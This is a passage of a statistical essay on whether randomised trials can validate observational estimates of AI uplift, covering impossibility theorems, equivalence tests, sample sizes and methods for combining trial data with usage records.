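Results of this kind go back to *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956), which studied averages of quantities that can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a quantity is zero for everyone except one person in a million, for whom it is 10 million. Its average is 10, but a sample of 150 people will almost certainly contain only zeros. Without a limit on how extreme rare values can be, no valid test can distinguish an average of zero from any other average, and no confidence interval that is always finite can be valid.

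Bertanha and Moreira call the failure of tests type A impossibility and the failure of confidence intervals type B. Theorem 3.4 is a type A result and Theorem 3.8 is a type B result. They also cite Donoho (1988), who found that some problems allow a valid lower bound but no valid interval that is finite at both ends. Confounding strength can likewise be bounded from below but not from above.

Success rates avoid the original problem because one participant can change the average of a yes-or-no outcome only by a limited amount, so a large enough trial can validate an average effect. It still can't validate an estimate for every kind of user. The proof depends on a group that makes up a small share of the population, and it holds even if the uplift in that group isn't enormous.

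Economists face a similar difficulty when they study programmes with a cutoff. To estimate the effect of summer school, they compare pupils just below and just above the test score that decides who attends. A jump in later results at the cutoff suggests an effect, but a smooth, very steep change would produce practically the same data, so economists can't tell the two apart unless they assume a limit on how steeply results can change with test scores. Bertanha and Moreira show that both types of impossibility arise here.

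A related result limits rejection as well as validation. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them reveals nothing about the other. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that when the third variable is continuous, no valid test of conditional independence has power against any alternative.

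Fawkes and colleagues apply this to hidden confounding. Without hidden confounding, people with the same recorded characteristics and the same access to AI would have the same distribution of results in the trial and in the records. This is a hypothesis of conditional independence, so a trial cannot reject it without further assumptions. Shah and Peters's proof works by hiding information in distant decimal places. For example, if trial participants succeed less often than similar people in the records, the two groups might differ in the tenth decimal place of their recorded experience, and that difference might explain the gap. This explanation is implausible, but it is consistent with the hypothesis, and no finite dataset can refute it.

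A falsification test of a fixed estimate avoids this problem because it tests specific numbers, such as an uplift of 40 points for every user. A trial can show that those numbers are wrong. Attributing the error to hidden confounding requires an assumption that rules out other explanations, such as imprecision in the tenth decimal place.

### What the result depends on

The theorem already assumes ideal conditions: a perfectly run trial, randomly drawn participants and transportability. If some kinds of user in the records never appear in the trial, validation is even harder, because the whole sliver could be among them. Only the premises about the users and the claim could make a difference.

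One assumption of the theorem is that at least some recorded characteristics are continuous, like age or hours of practice. If there are only two kinds of user, a researcher can test each kind separately and combine the results, as Shah and Peters point out. If the records sort people into a fixed list of profiles, any group for which the estimate is wrong must be at least as large as the rarest profile. With four equally common profiles, that group would include at least a quarter of users and be hard for a trial to miss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a fixed list, but if the rarest profile covers 1 user in 10,000, a 150-person trial still has at most a 6.5% chance of validating an estimate for every profile.

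Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, studied cases where people's characteristics fall between a few distinct profiles and a continuous scale. They asked when a confidence interval for the average outcome, given someone's characteristics, can become precise without assumptions about how the two are related. This depends on M, the number of profiles needed to cover most of the population. If M is much larger than n², where n is the sample size, the interval cannot become precise. If M is much smaller than n², the best possible width is proportional to M^(1/4)/n^(1/2), so halving the width for a given M takes four times as many participants.

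The square comes from counting pairs of participants. A trial of 150 people contains 11,175 pairs, so with 22,500 (150 squared) equally common profiles, the expected number of pairs with the same profile is about a half. Without such pairs, nobody can tell whether two people's results differ because of chance or because of their profiles. Six characteristics with five levels each already allow 15,625 combinations, though in practice most people may fall into far fewer. Lee and Barber also show that knowing exactly how common each profile is does not lower the minimum width their theorem sets. Usage logs that describe the user population perfectly would therefore not solve the problem, because how uplift depends on the profile would still be unknown.

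Claiming only that the estimate is right for most users, rather than almost every user, does not help when users' characteristics are continuous. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers a world where everyone has a 50% chance of success. If no two people in the sample have the same characteristics, the data look just like data from a world where half the people are certain to succeed and half are certain to fail, with the two kinds finely mixed together. A 95% confidence interval for a person's chance of success therefore has to be at least 95 percentage points wide on average to be valid in all such worlds, whatever the sample size. This is true even though the interval only has to be right for 95% of people.

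The same construction works for uplift. Suppose that in one world everyone succeeds 35% of the time without AI and 45% with it. In a second world, 35% of people succeed either way, 55% fail either way, and 10% succeed only with AI, with the three groups again finely scattered. An estimate of 10 points for everyone is right in the first world but wrong for every person in the second, where each person's uplift is either 100 points or zero. As long as no two participants share a profile, a trial cannot tell these worlds apart. It can still estimate the average uplift, which is 10 points in both.

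The theorem also assumes no limit on how sharply the error Δ(x) can vary. If the error could change by at most 10 points per year of experience, a 50-point spike would take five years to rise and five to fall, and would affect too many people for a large trial to miss. Assuming such a limit makes validation possible, but the researcher cannot in general learn the right limit from the trial. Barber cites earlier work showing that, for a person with given characteristics, no method can produce intervals that stay valid if the function is rough and are also as short as possible if it is smooth.

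Finally, the test has to be valid in every world at the sample size the researcher has. A weaker standard requires only that the error rate in each world fall to 5% as the trial grows. The theorem does not rule out a test that meets this standard, since a large enough trial will find any particular sliver. But the required size depends on how small the sliver is, which nobody knows in advance. Shah and Peters warn that under the weaker standard, at any sample size, there can be worlds where a test's error rate is still well above its stated level. A researcher with 150 participants cannot know whether she is in one of them.

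### Any fixed estimate, including a guess

The proof does not depend on where the estimate came from, so the theorem applies equally to a careful analysis of a million records, a forecaster's hunch and an AI model's guess from transcripts. Better records or a better judge could make an estimate more accurate, but a trial still could not confirm it for every kind of user. The theorem does not require confounding either, since an AI judge can be wrong about some kinds of task without it.

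Transcripts also easily satisfy the premise about continuous characteristics. No two long transcripts are alike, so if the estimate depends on the full text, almost every transcript is its own profile. METR compared its judge with 34 human labels. If the judge were badly wrong about a kind of task that makes up 1% of transcripts, a random sample of 34 would contain no example of it 71% of the time. A randomised trial would be better evidence than those labels, but it could also miss rare kinds of task.

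### Are such slivers artificial?

One objection is that the proof relies on cases no researcher takes seriously, such as uplift jumping by 50 points between 2.31 and 2.32 years of experience. Perhaps, then, researchers can ignore the result.

The people who prove such theorems largely accept this. Bertanha and Moreira stress that they do not mean valid inference is never possible, and they advise practitioners to restrict either the worlds they consider or the hypothesis they test. Shah and Peters likewise conclude that choosing a suitable test takes knowledge of the subject. Excluding slivers is reasonable, but the claim that an estimate is right for every kind of user then depends on that exclusion as well as on the trial. Researchers who make the claim should state the assumption so that others can dispute it.

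For uplift, it is not always safe to assume smooth variation. It would not be especially strange if AI decided the outcome for one person in ten, scattered finely through the population, and made no difference to the rest. If the records are detailed enough to single out individuals, τ(x) is each person's own uplift, and people with almost identical records could easily differ in whether AI gets them past a step where they would otherwise have failed. Existing trials provide little evidence that uplift varies smoothly, because they are too small to detect any but very large differences between groups. Misuse research calls for extra caution because the people who matter most may be a tiny minority.

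Bayesians have a different objection. They start from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible worlds before seeing the data, and update it with the data. They can give slivers a low probability and so validate the estimate without requiring the method to work in every conceivable world. This is legitimate, and Fawkes and colleagues do something similar when they assume that Δ(x) comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

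A small trial provides very little evidence that an estimate holds for every kind of user. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that 1 user in 10,000 gains far more than the records indicate. If such users exist, a 150-person trial will still include none of them 98.5% of the time, so finding none should lower her probability only from 1% to 0.985%. A colleague who started at 30% should end at 29.7%. By contrast, if both had thought average uplift was equally likely to be 40 points or 10, a trial result of 10 would lower the probability of 40 from 50% to about 0.1%.

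The trial would settle their disagreement about the average but barely reduce their disagreement about rare users. If one of them had given slivers a probability of zero, no trial result could change her mind. To make progress, they would need other evidence about how much uplift differs between similar people.

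## When validation is possible: averages, groups and sample size

A researcher who can't show that uplift is 10 percentage points for every kind of user can instead claim that it averages between 5 and 15 points in the population her trial samples. A large enough trial can validate that claim. The theorem depends on a group that is too small for a trial to detect but gains enough to make the claim false. When the outcome is success or failure, a group that small can't gain enough to make a claim about the average false.

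A very small group can barely change the average, because nobody's uplift can exceed 100 points. If everyone else gains 10 points, a group of 1 user in 10,000 can raise the average by at most 0.009 points. Raising it by 5 points would take at least 5.6% of users, all of whom would have to succeed with AI and fail without it. A trial of 150 people would include about eight such users on average. Chance variation could hide their effect in a trial that small, but not in a trial of several thousand.

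### The test for generic drugs

To sell a copy of a branded drug, a company has to show that the body absorbs about as much of the copy as of the original. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the usual method in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022), a draft that became final guidance in May 2026. The company gives both drugs to healthy volunteers, measures quantities such as the peak concentration in the blood, and divides the average for the copy by the average for the original. The ratio usually has to be between 80% and 125%, which are symmetrical in proportion because 100/80 equals 125/100. These limits reflect a clinical judgement that a drug outside them should not be sold.

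The method uses two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that the true ratio is below 80%, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is above 125%. The company must reject both at the 5% level, which amounts to showing that a 90% confidence interval for the ratio is entirely within the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter level, because a drug must pass both and its true ratio can't be both too low and too high. An unacceptable drug therefore passes at most 5% of the time.

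For uplift, the limits are the observational estimate plus or minus the margin. Suppose the observational estimate is 10 points, the margin is 5, and a trial with 75 people per arm also finds 10 points, from success rates of 45% and 35%. The 90% interval runs from about −3 to 23, far too wide to fit between 5 and 15. At these success rates the interval extends 13 points either way, so a different result would not have helped much. The interval can fit within the limits only if each arm has more than about 510 people. With fewer, the researcher can tell before recruiting anyone that the test will fail.

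In the standard design for trials comparing two drugs, each volunteer takes both on separate occasions, so stable differences between people cancel out. The FDA accepts separate groups for drugs that stay in the body too long for this to be practical. AI assistance is more like those drugs, since a novice who has spent eight weeks learning cell culture with AI can't unlearn it before trying again without AI. Most uplift trials therefore need separate groups, and more people than if each person could be tested both ways.

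### How many people it takes

Let p₁ be the success rate with AI, p₀ the rate without it, m the margin and n the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the trial's estimate is

s = √([p₁(1−p₁) + p₀(1−p₀)] / n)

The two tests validate the observational estimate if the trial's estimate is within m − 1.645s of it. If the observational estimate is exactly right, 80% of trials will land within 1.282s of it. For 80% power, which is the minimum the FDA recommends, m − 1.645s therefore has to equal 1.282s. Solving for n gives

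n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₀(1−p₀)] / m²

| Success rates | Margin | People per arm | Multiple of a 75-person arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% in both arms | 5 points | 390 | 5 |
| About 6% in both arms | 2 points | 2,400 | 32 |
| 45% with AI, 35% without | 5 points | 1,600 | 22 |
| 45% with AI, 35% without | 2 points | 10,200 | 136 |

The first two rows use roughly the success rate in the laboratory trial, which had about 75 people per arm. Trials of that size can reliably validate an average only to within about 11 points when success is that rare, and to within about 23 points in the running example.

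When few participants succeed, outcomes vary less, so a trial needs fewer people, but a 5-point margin is then very loose. An estimate of zero uplift would count as correct even if AI raised the success rate from 6% to nearly 11%. A 2-point margin is more useful, but a trial large enough to test it would cost about $60 million at the laboratory trial's average cost per participant. Much of the laboratory trial's cost was fixed, so the real figure could be far lower. Applying the FDA's limits of 80% and 125% to the ratio of two success rates near 6% would require about 5,400 people per arm.

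These numbers are also optimistic because they are correct only if the estimate is exactly right. If it is off by 2 points, which is within the 5-point margin, the running example needs about 3,300 people per arm instead of 1,600. The numbers are also based on a less strict significance level than the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects. Using 0.005 for each one-sided test would raise the 1,600 to about 2,800.

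The formula treats the observational estimate as a fixed number, which is appropriate if the claim is about that number. If the claim is that the records would give the right answer with unlimited data, chance error in the records matters too. The 1,000 records in the running example had a standard error of 2.8 points, so even an infinitely large trial would have only about a 10% chance of validating the records within 5 points.

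Planning for the wrong success rate gives the wrong sample size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people in the laboratory trial to succeed without AI. At that rate in both arms, a 5-point margin requires about 1,050 people per arm, compared with 390 at the rate they found. The FDA allows designs that recalculate the sample size partway through if the researchers fix the rules in advance. It says these designs are most useful when little is known beforehand.

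### When one test is enough

In misuse research, underestimating uplift is worse than overestimating it, so a researcher might run only the test that rules out an uplift more than 5 percentage points above the estimate. This reduces the required sample by about 28%, to roughly 280 people per arm when success is near 6% and 1,200 per arm in the running example.

By this standard, the laboratory trial is more informative than its non-significant result suggests. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is evidence that AI raised novices' chance of completing all three core tasks by no more than about 5 percentage points. However, Hong and colleagues did not set out to test this claim, and a margin chosen after seeing the result deserves less trust.

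The calculation is also rough, because it uses a normal approximation and the whole trial had only nine successes. The approximation gets worse as success gets rarer. If the true success rate were 1% in both arms, about 22% of trials with 75 people per arm would have no successes at all. The estimated standard error would then be zero, and an estimate of zero uplift would pass both tests however narrow the margin. With no successes among 75 people, an exact calculation still gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3.9% for the success rate.

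Some methods are valid at every sample size. The simplest uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each outcome is between 0 and 1. It ignores how little outcomes vary when success is rare, so using it would raise the 390 people per arm to about 1,900. Newer methods give narrower intervals. For an average of outcomes between 0 and 1, *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that an interval based on a test by Gaffke becomes essentially as narrow as any valid interval can be as the sample grows.

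### Several groups at once

A trial can also validate separate estimates for a few groups, such as novices and experts, if each group contains many people. The researcher runs the two tests within each group and validates the full set of estimates only if every group passes. A search for disagreements needs a Bonferroni correction, but this procedure doesn't, because if the estimate for novices is wrong, the set can pass only if the novices' tests wrongly pass, which happens at most 5% of the time.

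Requiring all four groups to pass lowers the trial's power. In the running example, a trial with 1,600 people per arm in each group would need about 13,000 people. Even if all four estimates were exactly right, they would all pass only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,400 people per arm in each group, or 19,400 altogether, compared with 3,300 for the overall average.

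That assumes the researcher can recruit equally from every group. If one group is 1% of the population and she can't recruit from it directly, she would need more than 300,000 people to find enough members of that group to validate the estimate for it.

Testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes about four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect, according to the AI evaluation guidelines. Splitting a sample in half multiplies the standard error of each half's uplift by √2, and subtracting one half's uplift from the other's multiplies it by √2 again. The standard error therefore doubles, and bringing it back down takes four times as many people. Under the guidelines, researchers should state when a trial is too small for subgroup analysis. The guidelines also suggest equivalence tests for claims that an effect is small or absent.

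*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves a general version of the result for groups. If outcomes fall within known limits, one can construct a valid interval for the average in each of K groups, and the typical width of these intervals is at most proportional to √(K/n), where n is now the total sample. Doubling the number of groups therefore requires twice as many people to keep the same bound on width. Each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its group's true average, so with 20 groups, up to one interval could be wrong on average.

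A researcher can also divide a continuous characteristic into groups before seeing the data, for example by grouping everyone with one to five years of experience. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this makes valid and increasingly precise intervals possible again. They also describe a smoother version, which takes a weighted average over people near a given level of experience, with the closest weighted most. Both methods replace a claim about people with an exact level of experience with a claim about an average over people with similar experience. An estimate can be right for the one-to-five-year group as a whole and still be 50 points too low for people with between 2.31 and 2.32 years of experience.

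### Impossible, underpowered or misread

If a 150-person trial fails to validate an estimate, the researcher's next step depends on her claim. Recruiting more people won't help if the claim covers every kind of user, so she has to add an assumption or claim less. If she claims only to estimate the average to within 5 points, the trial was too small, and one with 1,600 people per arm would probably validate a correct estimate.

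Some researchers instead run a falsification test, find no significant difference and mistakenly report that the trial agrees with the records. Suppose the records give an estimate of 40 points, the true uplift is 10, and the trial has only 20 people. The test would fail to reject the 40-point estimate about 70% of the time. Smaller trials reject it even less often, so a researcher who wants to confirm her records has an incentive to keep the trial small. An equivalence test removes this incentive, because smaller trials are less likely to pass it.

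An estimate can also fail a falsification test but pass an equivalence test. With 5,000 people per arm and an observed uplift of 13 points, the 90% interval would run from 11.4 to 14.6. A falsification test with no margin would reject an estimate of 10, since a gap of 3 points is about three standard errors. But the whole interval is between 5 and 15, so an equivalence test would validate the estimate if the researcher had decided that an error of up to 5 points was acceptable for their purpose.

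### Outcomes without an upper limit

All of this depends on the outcome being bounded. If a trial measured harm instead of success, a few people could change the average by any amount, and Bahadur and Savage's 1956 impossibility result would apply even to a single average.

For example, if one attempt in ten million causes 10 billion units of harm, such attempts add 1,000 units to the average, but a trial arm of 75 people has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. A valid confidence interval for the average has to allow for unseen disasters of any size. It therefore has to be infinitely long on average, as Angelopoulos and colleagues prove for outcomes with no limit in either direction.

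Harm can't be negative, which helps with one side of the interval. An unseen disaster can raise the average but can't lower it, so a valid lower limit is possible even though a valid upper limit is not. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, study tests of the hypothesis that such an average is at most 1. One of them resembles a series of bets. A gambler stakes a share t of her money on each observation x, which multiplies her money by 1 − t + tx. If the average really is at most 1, the bets don't favour her, so a large gain is evidence against the hypothesis. The p-value (a measure of how surprising the data would be if the hypothesis were true) is

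p = 1 / [largest value, for t between 0 and 1, of the product of (1 − t + txᵢ)]

If five attempts each caused 3 units of harm, the best stake would be all the money, which would grow 243-fold, and p would be 0.004. If one of the five had caused no harm, the best stake would be 70%, and p would be about 0.10. Zhu and Duchi prove that the p-value is valid at every sample size, even though the stake is chosen after seeing the data.

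Even this one-sided guarantee doesn't hold for uplift, because uplift is the difference between expected harm with AI and expected harm without it. To show that AI raised expected harm, a researcher needs a lower limit on the first and an upper limit on the second. The trial can't provide the upper limit, because the arm without AI could just as easily have missed a rare disaster.

Harm does have some maximum, but this helps little if the maximum is enormous. If the worst outcome is a million times the margin, a one-in-a-million chance of it shifts the average by the whole margin. Ruling out a chance that small takes about three million attempts without that outcome. Time is easier to limit, because an eight-hour deadline sets a maximum where there is no natural one. A trial can then validate the average time spent within those eight hours, but not how long the people who ran out of time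 would have needed.

Researchers can instead split expected harm into two parts. If AI changes how often attacks succeed but not how much damage a successful one does, then

extra expected harm per attempt = uplift in success × average harm per success

A trial can validate an estimate of uplift to within a margin, but the average harm per successful attack has to come from other evidence, such as past attacks. The assumption that AI doesn't make successful attacks more harmful also needs separate support.

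This formula also helps in choosing the margin. If a successful attack causes 1,000 units of harm on average, a 5-point margin allows an error of 50 units per attempt. Reducing that error to 1 unit would require a margin of 0.1 points and, at a success rate of 6%, nearly a million people per arm. With 75 people per arm, a trial can reliably validate an estimate to within 11 points, which is an error of about 110 units per attempt.

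## When a trial can correct an estimate

In the running example, the estimated uplift is 40 percentage points from the records and 10 from a trial of 150 people. Subtracting the 30-point gap from the records' estimate gives 10, which is just the trial's result, with the same standard error of about 8 points. The records add no information to this corrected estimate, whether there are 1,000 of them or a million.

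Averaging the trial's estimate with the corrected one doesn't help, as Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, show in one line. Let τ̂ be the trial's estimate of the average effect, ω̂ the records' estimate, and w any weight. If the estimated correction is τ̂ − ω̂, then

(1 − w)τ̂ + w(ω̂ + τ̂ − ω̂) = τ̂

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* that if a Bayesian researcher has no idea how large the records' bias might be, her estimate and uncertainty after seeing both datasets should be exactly what the trial alone would give her.

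Records can still make the trial's estimate more precise or extend it to people who were not in the trial. One way of gaining precision needs no assumption about the correction function Δ(x). The researcher uses the records to predict how well each participant will do, then subtracts that prediction from the participant's actual result before comparing the arms. Random assignment balances the predictions between the arms on average, so even badly confounded predictions don't bias the comparison. *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2026) develops similar estimators, which stay unbiased under any confounding in the records and at worst do slightly less well than an estimate from the trial alone.

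The gain depends on how well the recorded characteristics predict success. If they predicted it as well as training does in the running example, the standard error would fall from 8.0 to 6.8 points, as if the trial had about 200 participants instead of 150. But the result would still apply only to the kinds of people who took part. To learn more from the records, the researcher has to assume something about Δ(x).

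### The same error for everyone, or a straight line

The strongest assumption is that the records are wrong by the same amount for everybody. The trial is then used to estimate the average uplift, and the records are used to estimate how uplift differs between groups. Suppose the records give an uplift of 50 points for novices and 30 for experts, and a trial with equal numbers of each gives an average of 10. The average from the records is 40, which is 30 points higher than the trial's, so subtracting 30 from both estimates gives 20 for novices and 0 for experts. Each corrected estimate has a standard error of about 8 if the records are plentiful. With the trial alone, the standard error would be 11 for each group's uplift and 16 for the difference between the groups.

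Subtracting the error found in one group from the estimate for another fails if confounding differs between the groups. The 30-point error in the running example arises because training is 60 points more common among users. Among professionals that gap might be only 20 points, which would make the estimate from the records 10 points too high. If their true uplift is 10 points, the records would give 20, and subtracting 30 would give −10, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected estimate.

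Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, allow the error to vary along a straight line. They first fit ω̂(x), the estimate for people with characteristics x, to the records. They then score each trial participant as in the witness-function test (twice her result, with a minus sign if she worked without AI), so the average score among similar people estimates their uplift. Subtracting ω̂(x) from the score leaves a very noisy measurement of Δ(x) for that person. A regression then finds the coefficients θ that minimise

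Σ (scoreᵢ − ω̂(xᵢ) − θ·xᵢ)²

and the corrected estimate is ω̂(x) + θ·x. With years of experience as the only characteristic, θ·x stands for a line, a + bx.

Uplift can have any shape, because only the error has to be linear. Zero error also counts as linear, so this assumption is weaker than assuming no hidden confounding. Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate approaches the true conditional effect as both datasets grow. Among other conditions, the trial's participants must differ enough from one another to determine the line, but they need not include every kind of person in the records.

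Kallus and colleagues tried the method on a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. As the trial, they used a random 10% to 50% of the 2,811 rural and inner-city pupils. For the observational records, they added urban and suburban pupils and left out every small-class pupil whose test scores were in the top half, which made small classes look worse than they were. At every trial size, the corrected estimates were more accurate than estimates from either dataset alone. However, they removed the high scorers in both kinds of area, so the error had the same source inside and outside the trial. Their test therefore provides little evidence about what happens when confounding works differently among the people the trial left out.

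Even when the error is linear, a small trial may not estimate the line precisely enough to extend it. Suppose 150 participants have between 0 and 4 years of experience, spread evenly, and the researcher wants to correct the records for people with 10 years. The slope would have a standard error of about 7 points per year. Ten years is 8 years above the participants' average, so the correction there would have a standard error of about 56 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 18,600 participants.

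### A limit on steepness

A weaker assumption lets the error bend but not too sharply. If Δ(x) can change by at most L points per year of experience, a deviation that rises h points above its surroundings needs at least h/L years to rise and h/L years to fall. It therefore spans at least 2h/L years. In a trial of 150 people spread evenly over 20 years of experience, a 50-point deviation would include this many of them:

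| Limit on steepness (L) | Narrowest span | Participants in it | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per year | 10 years | 75 | About 60% |
| 100 points per year | 1 year | 7 or 8 | About 11% |

The last column assumes that the researcher already knows which span to examine and compares the arms within it, where the deviation averages 25 points. At either end of the range, a deviation only has to rise, so half the width is enough.

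The problem gets much harder when a deviation depends on several characteristics. A deviation that covers half the range of one evenly spread characteristic applies to half the participants. If it covers half the range of each of five unrelated, evenly spread characteristics, it applies to 1 in 32, or about five people in a trial of 150. With ten such characteristics it applies to 1 in 1,024, and the trial will probably include none of them.

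Fawkes and colleagues instead describe smoothness with a Gaussian process, as an example of an assumption under which their impossibility theorem no longer applies. Before the trial, the error at each x has a normal distribution centred on zero, and the errors of similar people are strongly correlated. Each participant's result then provides more information about the error for people like her than for people less like her.

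The scores that Kallus and colleagues used are hard to model with a standard Gaussian process. If two nearly identical people both succeed, the one with AI gets a positive score and the one without it a negative score. The model can fit this difference as pure noise and capture almost none of the signal. Fawkes and colleagues therefore added a second smooth function to account for the difference between the arms.

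The tests of the method used simulated errors drawn from Gaussian processes, so the smoothness assumption was true. In the main simulation, with 1,000 trial participants and ten characteristics, the method's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 78.5% of the time. A second experiment, with 400 participants, combined simulated outcomes with the real characteristics of families in a trial of an infant health programme. The intervals in that experiment contained the true effect 83.1% of the time.

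The reason seems to be that the method correctly assumed errors were smooth but underestimated their size. For people unlike any participant, its intervals were about 3.92 units wide, which is the width it would produce if it assumed that errors had a standard deviation of 1. But the average squared error of its estimates was about 2, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Intervals 3.92 units wide would contain 83% of such errors, which is almost exactly the share they did contain.

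Enough data can make up for a mistake like this. With five characteristics, coverage rose to 93.5% with 1,000 participants and 95% with 2,500. With ten characteristics, it reached only 81% even with 2,500 participants. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025), which combines a Gaussian process for the records with a simpler correction from the trial, also warns that results can mislead if the researcher specifies these starting assumptions badly.

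Fawkes and colleagues also derived wider bounds that should contain the true effect for every kind of user at once, if their assumptions hold. The bounds contained the true effects in all 100 runs of an experiment based on the infant health data. But with 500 participants they averaged 21 units wide, about eight times the width of the ordinary intervals from a similar experiment with 400 participants. They narrowed to 3.8 units only with 10,000 participants.

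### Beyond the people in the trial

Intervals from a Gaussian process widen outside the trial's support because the errors there are less correlated with the errors among the trial's participants. Suppose a researcher starts with a standard deviation of s for the error among people with ten years of experience. If she then learns the exact error for another group, and the two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation falls to s√(1 − ρ²). This is 44% of s when ρ is 0.9, but 99.5% of s when ρ is 0.1, in which case she has learned almost nothing about the first group. Adding more participants of the same kind doesn't narrow the intervals outside the support. When Fawkes and colleagues increased their simulated trial from 1,000 people to 2,500, those intervals stayed about 3.92 wide.

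For people unlike any trial participant, the expected correction returns to zero, so the method gives the original estimate from the records with a wide interval around it.

The table below shows what a researcher with plentiful records would conclude about people with ten years of experience. The uplift estimated from the records is 40 points for everyone. The trial's 150 participants again have 0 to 4 years of experience, and their average uplift is 10 points, with no sign of a trend.

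| Assumption about the records' error | Estimated uplift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 10 | −6 to 26 |
| Changes by at most 2 points per year | 10 | −22 to 42 |
| Changes by at most 10 points per year | 10 | −86 to 100 |
| Follows a straight line | 10 | −99 to 100 |
| Gaussian process with a standard deviation of 20 points, uncorrelated at this distance | 40 | 1 to 79 |

Every row uses the same data. An interval from −86 to 100 is nearly useless, since uplift can only range from −100 to 100. The interval in the first row is narrow because we assumed that nothing about the error changes between four and ten years of experience.

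### Weighting the records by their agreement with the trial

Shrinkage estimators don't require any particular shape for Δ(x). They move the trial's estimate for each group part of the way towards the records' estimate, and they give the records less weight when the two disagree. In the version by Rosenman, Basse and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators*, the weight on the records, if all groups matter equally, is

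λ = (sum of the trial's variances) / (sum of the squared gaps between the estimates)

with a maximum of 1. If 150 participants form four equal groups, each group's uplift has a standard error of about 16 points. With a gap of 30 points in every group, λ is 16²/30², or 0.28, and a trial estimate of 10 moves to 18.5. With a gap of 60 points, λ falls to 0.07 and the estimate moves only to about 14. Very biased records therefore do limited damage.

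Rosenman and colleagues prove that combining the trial with the records gives a total squared error across groups that is, on average over repeated trials, no higher than the trial's alone, however biased the records are. This requires at least four groups, and more if their sizes or variances differ a lot. Each group must also have the same average effect in the trial and in the records, so the guarantee does not hold if the trial's volunteers gain less than ordinary users. Because the guarantee covers only the total, the estimate for one group can get worse while the others improve. That is a serious drawback if the group is novices and the question is whether a model gives them dangerous abilities.

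They suggest checking the weight against Γ, the measure of hidden confounding that De Bartolomeis and colleagues also use. The researcher works out which Γ would make her weight the best choice. If that Γ is 1.01, she is relying on the records as if they were almost free of confounding, and should probably rely on them less. In the running example, the true Γ is 4.

*Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates* (2023) adds a second step that moves the combined estimate towards zero. This can reduce average error, but in misuse research it also makes a real uplift look smaller.

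A single average needs a different method, because the guarantee for several groups doesn't apply. A common approach is to run a falsification test, use the more precise estimate if the test doesn't reject it, and otherwise use the unbiased one. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, show that this performs badly when the bias is moderate, because the test often misses it. Their example is a study of newspapers and voter turnout, with one precise but possibly biased estimate and a noisier one that they treat as unbiased. When the bias was close to the size the test could just detect, choosing by test gave a squared error 75% higher than always using the unbiased estimate. Their own estimators, which move gradually between the two estimates, had a squared error about 40% lower than the unbiased estimate's if there was no bias, and 29% to 39% higher if the bias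 was large.

According to Chen and colleagues, records help only if their bias is smaller than the trial's standard error, which is about 8 points in the running example. They found that a researcher can use shrinkage to get nearly the full gain in accuracy without knowing the bias in advance. But a valid confidence interval can't be much shorter than the trial's own unless she has good reason to believe that the bias is small.

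### A known size or direction of bias

A researcher who can defend a maximum bias B can shorten the interval. Chen and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and then extend the usual interval by B at each end. With the 1,000 records and a maximum bias of 5 points, the interval extends about 10 points either way, compared with 16 for the trial alone. With a million records, it extends just over 5 points either way, and nearly all of that is the allowance for bias.

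If the limit on bias is set too low, the combined estimate will be precise but wrong. In the running example, it would be about 37 points, with an interval from 26 to 47, although the true uplift is 10. The trial would reveal this mistake, because a 30-point gap is far more than chance and a 5-point bias can explain. But the trial would often miss a true bias of 15 points.

Researchers can also show how their conclusion depends on B, the maximum bias they assume. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) calculate an interval for each value of B and report the value at which a significant result is no longer significant. Suppose the records give an uplift of 12 points and the trial gives 10, which is not significant by itself. Under the simplest weighting, the conclusion that AI helps at all would hold for any bias up to about 8 points, roughly one standard error of the trial.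 Lin and colleagues recommend a more cautious weighting that limits the effect of a large bias. A misuse researcher could test against the uplift that would call for stronger safeguards instead of against zero.

The Bayesian counterpart gives the bias a probability distribution instead of a fixed limit. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Data Fusion* (2026) develops a version in which the records' influence on the final estimate does not grow with their number, so a very large set of logs cannot overwhelm a small trial.

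Sometimes a researcher knows the direction of the bias but not its size. Kallus and colleagues give the example of "dutiful" patients, who seek treatment more often and would also be healthier without it, so records overstate the benefit of treatment. If people who adopt AI are similarly more motivated or better trained, the estimate from records is an upper bound on uplift. Suppose the records give 12 points and the trial gives 10. The researcher could take the lower end of her interval from the trial and the upper end from the records. Her interval would then run from −6 to about 17, instead of the trial's −6 to 26.

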